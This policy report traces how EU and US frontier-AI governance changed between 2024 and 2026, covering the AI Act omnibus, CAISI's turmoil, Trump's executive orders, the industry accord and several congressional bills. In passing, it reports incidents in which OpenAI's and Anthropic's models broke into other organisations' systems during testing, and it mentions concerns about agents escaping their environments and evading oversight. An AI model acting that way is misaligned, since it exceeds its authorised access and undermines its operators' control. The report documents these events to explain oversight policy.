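The AI omnibus tested the AI Act's durability more than the passage of time had, because it gave a new Parliament and new commissioners an opportunity to reopen the Act. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position the following March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (Mediafax, *Aplicațiile de tip nudifier, interzise*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models.

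| Change since 2024 | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Omnibus delays duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 | Slight. Most of these duties cover uses such as hiring and lending, though some cover critical infrastructure |
| Omnibus bans AI-generated intimate images of real people and child abuse material | None |
| Commission withdraws its proposed liability law, 2025 | Indirect. It would have made it easier for victims to sue over harm from AI |
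| Rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 | Direct, and on schedule |
| Commission can enforce those rules from August 2026 | Direct, and on schedule |

The omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which Tudorache had described to the teenagers, but kept the timetable for the model rules, which make him a champion of catastrophic-risk policy. One possible reason is that few European companies have to follow the model rules. Those rules may also have needed no delay because the code of practice already explained how to comply with them. According to Mediafax, legislators delayed the high-risk duties so that the guidance and technical standards companies need would be ready first.

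A year earlier, in July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the rules for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems. The Commission refused. In Stephenson's terms, the cost of repeal was high, because Parliament and most national governments would have had to agree to a delay within weeks. The Commission also had its own reason to keep the rules, since they made it the regulator of the world's largest AI companies.

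Tudorache's absence from these negotiations did no visible harm. He was inside the Commission throughout and may have given advice, but a colleague was responsible for the omnibus. Neither of the original rapporteurs led the work in Parliament. Duball reports in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* that McNamara led it for the civil liberties committee and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, led it for the internal market committee. Christian Vigenin, who led for Benifei's Socialist group, warned that simplification must not become deregulation, according to Fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*. His arguments were about privacy and citizens' rights. The negotiators seem to have focused mostly on other parts of the Act, so McNamara and his colleagues never had to defend the systemic-risk chapter against a determined attack.

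### A law waiting for its powers

For most of its first two years, the AI Act gave the EU less access to frontier models than Britain had without any law. Sunak's personal requests to three chief executives had produced results faster than the Act did. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting to test it. UK AISI had already tested the model. OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models, which was welcome but left the decision with the company.

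Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. According to tportal, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Britain's access still depends on the goodwill of AI companies and the US government, as Narayan discovered when the White House cut it off. The EU has a legal claim to access, but if the US banned it, companies would have to disobey one or the other.

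The unit using these powers is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 36 people and tportal at 37, slightly below Virkkunen's figure. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people. Even if all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have had fewer than half the 200 staff Voss wanted for the two units.

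Within about three weeks, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients, Uuk told Jahangir, citing the news service MLex. The Commission was also looking into the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first real test of the rules.

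These steps followed a timetable that Tudorache and his fellow negotiators had set in the Act, so the new powers did not depend on any official taking an interest in catastrophic risk. AP reports that the Commission's announcement named "loss of control" and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the dangers it would police. These terms describe a legal duty for the Commission, while ministers elsewhere have had to choose to use them.

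Politicians' interest did rise in response to events. Virkkunen had been in office for about twenty months when the Hugging Face attack became public, and Uuk's examples of her speaking about loss of control, including an appearance on Finnish television, came after it. In her September address, von der Leyen warned of AI agents escaping their environments and of systems that might one day improve themselves. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that she wanted developers to pace their work, as Dario Amodei had just proposed. The Commission's spokesman sounded much less certain that month when asked whether the Commission wanted frontier development to speed up or slow down. He said it favoured innovation that complied with the Act, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026). Euronews' *Is curtailing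 AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that some members of Parliament doubted that Europe could set the pace when most leading developers are elsewhere.

The Act also has two problems that its timetable cannot solve. Its model rules were written mainly for models that companies put on the European market, but the summer's break-ins happened during testing. Scientific advisers have since called for stronger oversight of models that companies use internally. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose those decisions. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would help with both problems.

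Closing such gaps may require new legislation, and the choice of commissioner matters most here because only the Commission can formally propose it. Members of the European Parliament can ask for a proposal but, unlike American senators, cannot introduce bills themselves. Voss and Benifei can press for stronger rules, but Virkkunen repeatedly said at the Dublin AI summit in October 2026 that the existing Act was enough.

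## The change of US administration and the officials who left with it

Biden's executive order was his administration's main measure on catastrophic AI risk, but it lacked the legal protection that kept the EU's model rules on schedule. Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and almost every senior official who had worked on the issue left at about the same time. Sixteen months later, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

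### Who left with Biden

Biden signed the 2023 order, but a small group of appointees did most of the work on AI.

| Official | What they ran | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Reed | AI policy across the White House, as deputy chief of staff | January 2025 | Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology |
| Ben Buchanan | AI policy, as White House special adviser | January 2025 | Johns Hopkins University, and later also an adviser to Anthropic |
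| Jake Sullivan | National Security Council | January 2025 | Harvard University |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology policy at the National Security Council | January 2025 | Anthropic |
| Gina Raimondo | Commerce Department, including the US AI Safety Institute and chip export controls | January 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank |
| Arati Prabhakar | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | January 2025 | Left government |
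| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute, as its first director | February 2025 | Anthropic |

Reed chaired the White House AI Council, which the order had created to keep the agencies to their deadlines. In October 2024, Sullivan's staff produced a national security memorandum that made the institute the companies' main government contact for safety testing. White House staff and cabinet members leave with their president, so Trump did not have to dismiss any of these people, except possibly Kelly. Several of them would probably have left even if Kamala Harris had won, but their replacements would have had more reason to continue the work.

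Three of the seven went on to work for Anthropic or advise it. As with Sunak, there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected what they did in government, and few other employers need people who know how to test whether an AI model can help someone make bioweapons. But Trump's advisers came to treat Anthropic as an opponent, and the moves made it easier to dismiss policies these officials had written as the company's own.

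### What ended on 20 January

Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148, whose title refers to "harmful" executive actions. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

The most important loss was the requirement to report on the largest training runs. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made these reports routine, but it had not finalized the regulation when Biden left office, and nobody in the new administration had any reason to do so. Reed's council also ended. Agencies kept the guidance and testing tools they had already produced, but they no longer had instructions to improve them.

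| Part of Biden's programme | First months under Trump | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs | Ended | No federal duty to report |
| Tests for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers | Continued where agencies chose to | The National Security Agency (NSA) has the lead on cyber tests |
| Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Survived | Renegotiated, with similar agreements for Google, Microsoft and xAI |
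| The institute itself | Survived, with a new name from June 2025 | Still testing, but without a permanent head or public reports |
| Export controls on AI chips | Mostly survived until May 2025 | Looser, especially for China |

The agreements, which the institute had signed with the two companies in August 2024, survived because they did not depend on the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they gave the institute access to major new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results. Revoking the order did not close the institute either, because the order had not created it. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency also kept working with Anthropic, and in August 2025 the two announced a tool for spotting dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

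Export controls had a firmer basis in a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department restrict sales of sensitive technology. In her last week, Raimondo used it to issue a rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. The statute allowed such rules but did not require them, and Trump's Commerce Department dropped this one in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The administration later also loosened the older restrictions on sales to China.

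### From safety institute to standards centre

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The American delegation did not include staff from the US AI Safety Institute. In June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

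CAISI's mission changed along with its name. Lutnick told it to assess foreign models, particularly for hidden vulnerabilities, and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. He also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His examples did not include loss of control, which had also been missing from Peter Kyle's announcement in Britain four months earlier. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift in American policy from AI safety, such as making models share human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack.

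CAISI's daily work changed less than its remit. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people had expected the institute to turn from safety to acceleration, yet it went on testing models. According to Executive Gov, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards so that it could see what the models could do. Two of its published evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave Republicans a reason to like CAISI that had nothing to do with Biden. In a letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised it for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese platforms (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

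### CAISI's directors

Kelly left in early February 2025, and for more than a year CAISI had no permanent director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, but he lasted only four days. The White House asked him to resign when it realised where he used to work, according to the Washington Post, whose explanation is repeated by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

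That leaves few candidates. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for one of the companies that build them, and Britain has hired some of its own institute's staff from those companies. Somebody in the Commerce Department apparently wanted an expert in the job when Burns was appointed, but his removal shows that the department had little say over who held it.

Chris Fall took over a week later. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had since been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, cited press reports in August that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, and asked the department to justify the removals (Khanna, 2026). The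 official's account is plausible, since Fall was already advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job. But a planned handover usually has a named successor, and Commerce said in July that it would name a new director within weeks.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. Raman, an engineer from Purdue University, had joined NIST on 30 June, shortly after the Senate confirmed him and a large group of other nominees by 46 to 43, the American Institute of Physics reported. He was still acting head in early November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

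The Associated Press also reports that by then the institute had lost staff and stopped publishing its findings, and that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had decided that AI should be called "super intelligence" (this report continues to use CAISI).

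CAISI stopped publishing reports in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. In May, the Commerce Department had removed details of the Google, Microsoft and xAI testing agreements from its website without saying why. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish again where possible, and Representative Khanna, a Democrat, asked in August what had justified the ban. OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, wanted the government to give the institute more money and support. The administration did not give way for at least five months.

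Secrecy about some of the results may have been justified, because a detailed account of how well a model can attack a bank could help criminals. But CAISI had been publishing on Chinese models for months without obvious harm, and a general halt to publication also hid findings that posed no such risk.

Then in October the White House arranged for three senior CAISI officials to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. In November sources told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politicians will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think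 being near the president could bring CAISI influence and money. Both could happen. CAISI needs influence to be useful, but its test results would be less useful if people suspected that the White House had edited them.

### Sacks and Krishnan

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump named his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, shaped the White House's AI policy until the spring of 2026. Sacks thought fears of runaway AI had proved wrong, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would hurt its smaller competitors. According to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, he presided over the relaxation of Biden's chip restrictions.

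Sacks left on 26 March 2026. He was a special government employee, limited to 130 days of work a year, and he said he had reached that limit. There is no sign that he lost an argument over safety. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, which let him keep advising Trump on a wider range of subjects.

His colleague Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, left at the end of June to start an organisation that would influence AI policy from outside government. Krishnan shared Sacks's enthusiasm for American dominance in AI but evidently found it compatible with testing models before release, which makes him harder to class as a sceptic. He helped to negotiate the agreements that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's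 top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person who continued to represent their outlook in the White House after they left. He had worked with both on a federal law to displace state AI laws.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, did more than any other official to bring it to the White House's attention. He worried about what such a model could do to banks. Axios reports that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had seldom involved herself in AI policy but took Bessent's concerns seriously and helped restore contact with Anthropic. Neither had any history with the issue, and both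 came to it through financial stability, which hardly featured in the debates of 2023.

The government's new testing agreements followed on 5 May. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, says Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who had left his job eight weeks earlier, and other people in the technology industry. Like Henry de Zoete in Britain, Sacks still had influence after leaving office, though his worked against a stronger measure.

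Trump signed a narrower order, number 14409, on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
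3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Participation is voluntary for companies, and the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. It also does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it might escape its operators' control.

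*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before deployment. That is true of the White House, but CAISI had been testing unreleased models throughout. The order gives CAISI no role of its own. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

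The Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked. Biden's order required developers to report, whereas cooperation under Trump's is voluntary. But Biden's order gave the government no right to examine models, and it used the amount of computing in training as a rough guide to danger, while the NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do. As written, Trump's scheme gives the government a closer look at participating companies' models than Biden's order required.

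The administration went well beyond voluntary cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* describes what appears to be the same episode, in which Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks because he thought the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Biden never did anything comparable. The administration imposed the restrictions on one company without published criteria, and NDTV notes that CAISI had been on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest decisions on AI.

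### The accord and Jay Clayton

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public in July. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Trump dismissed most of this, but on 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the companies' promises as internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump described it as "morally binding" and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

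Another order that month required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term refers to the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). American officials who say "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, and their use of the term is not evidence that they share the worries of the people who coined it.

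On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate the government's work on AI. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he regards AI as a "national security issue" but rejects a pause because other countries would keep developing it. Vance, who had complained in Paris about hand-wringing, and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

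The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should deal with AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. They commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies give early warning of hacks and other incidents. The Force told companies that it would not tolerate late reports, but has not said what would happen to a company that reports late.

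The science advisers' council is writing the report, so its co-chair, Sacks, has a say in how Trump's government describes the risks. His position has moved a little. In September, KUNR reports, he backed Sam Altman and Dario Amodei's warnings and the idea of slowing down, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That left any slowdown to the companies, with no offer of government help.

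The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", an understated description of loss of control that clearly refers to the summer's break-ins. A board committee at each company should also meet by the end of January to review compliance. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the published commitments do not cover what the government will do with the findings.

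Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press article what government testing is for if the companies are hiring their own evaluators. The administration has not answered. An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it has no access to classified information about weapons, and the company can replace it. Those are the main reasons to have a public institute, and CAISI would need more than its current $10 million and acting director to do the job properly.

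### Did Trump take up Biden's programme?

Trump adopted part of the departed officials' agenda. By December 2026 his administration had arrangements to examine models before release and a review covering biological weapons and control of AI systems, and it had promised a channel for reporting incidents. It had not restored mandatory reporting, and it gave most of the work to the security agencies rather than to the institute Raimondo had founded.

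The dates suggest that events were the main cause. Trump's White House created no new measure on frontier risk for almost fifteen months, then produced testing agreements within about four weeks of the Mythos announcement and an order within eight. The accord and Clayton's appointment came after the summer's break-ins and the public alarm in September. The content of the measures also suggests this. The June order is about hacking, the ability that made Mythos frightening, and the accord deals with models getting into other people's systems, as the companies' models had done. If officials had instead rediscovered the arguments of 2023 on their own, they would probably have given more space to biological weapons, which were prominent then.

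People who stress the surviving institutions can reply that a government cannot arrange tests from nothing in four weeks. CAISI already had agreements to copy and staff who knew how to run an evaluation, and companies were used to handing over models early. Nine months before Mythos, the AI Action Plan, which Krishnan helped write, had called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so there was some interest in testing before the shock. If the institute had been closed in 2025, which would have been easy, the May agreements would have taken much longer.

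This explains the May agreements well, but what came afterwards less well. In June the White House gave the cyber tests to the NSA, silenced CAISI and left it without a permanent director, when the obvious way to build on CAISI's work was to expand it. In October it moved three CAISI officials to the White House, which suggests that it eventually wanted their knowledge, though a White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Raimondo's institute made testing quicker to start, but Bessent and Wiles decided to start it, and there is no evidence that CAISI persuaded either of them.

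Sacks's departure may also have helped. He left less than two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the White House's chief sceptic was gone when it faced its first serious shock. It is impossible to know how much this mattered, because he could still delay the May order by telephone. But turnover can remove a policy's opponents as well as its champions, and Bessent would have had a harder argument to win if Sacks had still been running AI policy in April.

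The three questions of the inheritance test give mixed results. The institute survived in a weakened form, but the order did not survive. The administration's documents now name some of the risks. A memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June requires AI used for national security to be "steerable, and controllable", and the Force's review covers biosecurity. Trump himself has mostly dismissed the warnings. His administration did advance measures, but they came long after he took office and soon after particular incidents, so inheritance explains little of their timing.

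Trump's order and the Force are as easy to cancel as Biden's order was, and the accord lasts only as long as the companies choose to honour it. Making any of this permanent would take an act of Congress.

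## Mitt Romney's retirement and who took up the issue in Congress

On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney introduced a bill that would have let the Commerce Department stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. The bill expired on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended and Romney retired from the Senate. By late 2026, lawmakers were circulating half a dozen major proposals on frontier AI, with sponsors as far apart politically as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, but none of the lead sponsors had belonged to Romney's group.

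### From framework to bill

Romney, Reed, Moran and King presented their April 2024 framework as a draft for discussion and asked for comments by 17 May, according to the Office of Senator Reed. Eight months later they and Maggie Hassan produced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). They had settled on the Commerce Department as the overseer and made the proposal milder. Developers would no longer have to notify the government before training a model. A review would replace the licence required before release, and developers could then release the model unless an official forbade it.

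S. 5616 largely kept the framework's definition of a covered model, including the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but added the condition that people in the United States be able to use the model. The sponsors said nobody had built such a model yet. The bill would have required the commerce secretary to tell Congress every two years whether the definition needed changing.

The review would have worked like this:

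1. A new AI Safety Review Office designs a test of how far a model could help someone create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what that person could do without it.
2. The developer runs the test itself, then sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The office decides whether to open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
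4. If the safeguards are inadequate, the head of the office can prohibit the release and has to explain why.
5. The developer can submit more material and ask for another review, or appeal to the commerce secretary.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day, but the office would have had to act before these penalties applied. A summary from Senator Hassan's office describes a "presumption of approval" for developers. The bill doesn't use that phrase, but it has much the same effect because the review is optional and the text doesn't expressly require developers to wait for the result. The senators left the deadlines to later regulations.

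The office would have had $50 million and a Senate-confirmed under secretary with a background in national security. It could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service pay scales, which might have helped it avoid the recruitment problems of the EU's AI Office. Eight government agencies would each have lent it at least one employee.

The bill also kept the framework's checks on the foreign customers of chip sellers and cloud providers. Owners of data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would have had to report the locations of those centres. At full capacity, such a data centre would take about twelve days to perform the 10²⁶ operations needed to train a covered model.

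### What the review would have missed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had asked Romney's group to add the danger of losing control of an AI system. The group instead barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could look at "unforeseen challenges and new risks" only in a study for Congress every two years.

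S. 5616 also counted a model as "deployed" only when a company gave outsiders access to it, so the review did not apply to models used only inside the company. The bill would therefore have given the government little say over the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. It required developers to protect their models from theft, but that requirement did not address how to contain the models themselves.

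S. 5616 would have been more useful for Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed the White House, since the bill clearly covered cyber risk. In 2026, the Trump administration made Anthropic restrict a model for nearly three weeks without publishing its criteria, whereas the bill would have provided a standard test, a written explanation and an appeal.

The narrow list of risks was probably deliberate. In September 2023, a subcommittee chaired by Hassan, with Romney as its senior Republican, held a hearing on AI and national security, which the bill cites in its findings. The two parties could still cooperate on national security. The bill's title was written for the same audience, and Romney said he hoped the bill would help "the incoming administration" as well as Congress. A month later, Trump made American dominance the aim of his AI policy, but he used it as a reason to dismantle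 Biden's programme.

### Why nobody filed it again

The Senate sent S. 5616 to its Commerce Committee just before Christmas, with about two weeks of the Congress left. That was too little time for a contested bill to pass both houses. Romney can't have expected a vote, and introducing the bill was a way of leaving a finished text for somebody else.

The bill would have been easy to reintroduce, since its text could be reused and four of its five sponsors were still in office. Jerry Moran was especially well placed to do so because he sat on the Commerce Committee and his party had just won the majority. Yet there is no sign that Reed, Moran, King or Hassan reintroduced it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals, describes frontier-model plans by eight current and incoming members, none of them from Romney's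 group. The survey could have missed a bill that never advanced, but by the autumn of 2026 senators were openly looking for a bipartisan text on catastrophic risk, and a pending bill backed by a Republican, two Democrats and an independent would have been hard to overlook.

This fits the expectation that an unpassed bill needs a new sponsor, and it suggests that the four had supported Romney's project without wanting to lead it themselves. But their reluctance may have had little to do with Romney, because a bill to create an "AI safety" office had poor prospects in 2025, when the vice president was mocking the word "safety" and the commerce secretary was removing it from the name of his department's institute.

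John Curtis, the Republican who succeeded Romney in the Senate, is not a lead sponsor of any of the main frontier-AI bills of 2025 and 2026. His best-known technology bill, written with the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly, would make social media companies liable for some of what their algorithms recommend. He may have worked on AI safety less publicly. Utah voters elected him to represent their state, and he had no particular duty to continue one of his predecessor's side projects.

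The closest Romney had to a successor on this issue in Utah was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who used to work at Google. Fiefia wrote a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. The episode shows the opposition Moran would have faced if he had refiled S. 5616, but it suggests a Republican could defy the White House on this subject and survive politically.

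### Anna Eshoo's two bills

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, left the House on the day Romney left the Senate. In 2023 she and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have required the health department to study whether AI could help someone develop a new pathogen or a chemical weapon. A generous count of the 2024 champions would include her as a tenth, although her bill required only an assessment and put no duty on developers. The bill also lapsed. Ed Markey and Ted Budd, who had sponsored the Senate version, stayed in office. In June 2026 Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to let CAISI publish again.

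Another of Eshoo's AI bills did better. It would have established a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-sponsored it, reintroduced it in 2025 and later put the same idea into a much larger draft. The two bills probably fared differently more because of their subjects than because of Eshoo. Universities lobby for the computing power, while few organisations have a comparable stake in a study of pathogens.

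### Hawley and Blumenthal, who stayed

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, two years after their licensing outline. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, and developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before releasing them. The programme would test for weapons risks, loss of control, and broader harms such as threats to civil liberties and jobs.

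Hawley and Blumenthal filed the bill seven months before Mythos and ten months before the Hugging Face break-in became public, when the White House was hostile to the whole subject. That timing makes it the best example of a sponsor continuing to press the issue without events to draw attention to it. Hawley did not qualify as a champion in 2023, when his main worry was monopoly, but he does now because he sponsored a bill on loss of control.

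The two senators inherited nothing obvious from Romney. His framework included the Energy Department as one option, but they had started work on their own outline before his framework existed. They had time, a bipartisan partnership and, in Hawley, a member of the majority. A year later their AI bill had still not received a vote, and Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders to hold one.

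That limits how much anyone can blame on Romney's retirement. If he had stayed, he would very likely have reintroduced S. 5616, and it would very likely have remained in committee, like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

### A safety bill as the price of preemption

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came to frontier safety through a dispute over who should regulate AI. Technology companies wanted preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After the Senate vote, anyone who still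 wanted preemption needed to offer something in exchange, and federal safety rules were the obvious choice.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues published their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in the first week of June 2026. It ran to 269 pages, much of it about workers and education. The safety provisions, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, applied to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies would:

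- publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
- cover risks from models they use internally, including a model that evades oversight;
- hire a licensed outside organisation to check their compliance twice a year;
- report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours.

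The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, for three years, after which its authority would end. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

Most of those numbers came from California. Scott Wiener followed SB 1047 with a milder law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 has the same $500 million threshold as the draft, the same definition based on 50 people and $1 billion, and the same reporting deadlines. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Wiener, a state senator, therefore did more than any other champion to shape the leading House bill.

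Trahan's proposal still drew criticism. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In a letter, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, predicted that companies would use the preemption clause in court to challenge many kinds of state laws. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, approved of the overall effort but thought the audits were too aggressive.

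### The FRONTIER Act and its rewrite

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the outside auditors, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Crowell & Moring, this power extends to development and internal use, so it would apply to the kind of model that S. 5616 did not cover.

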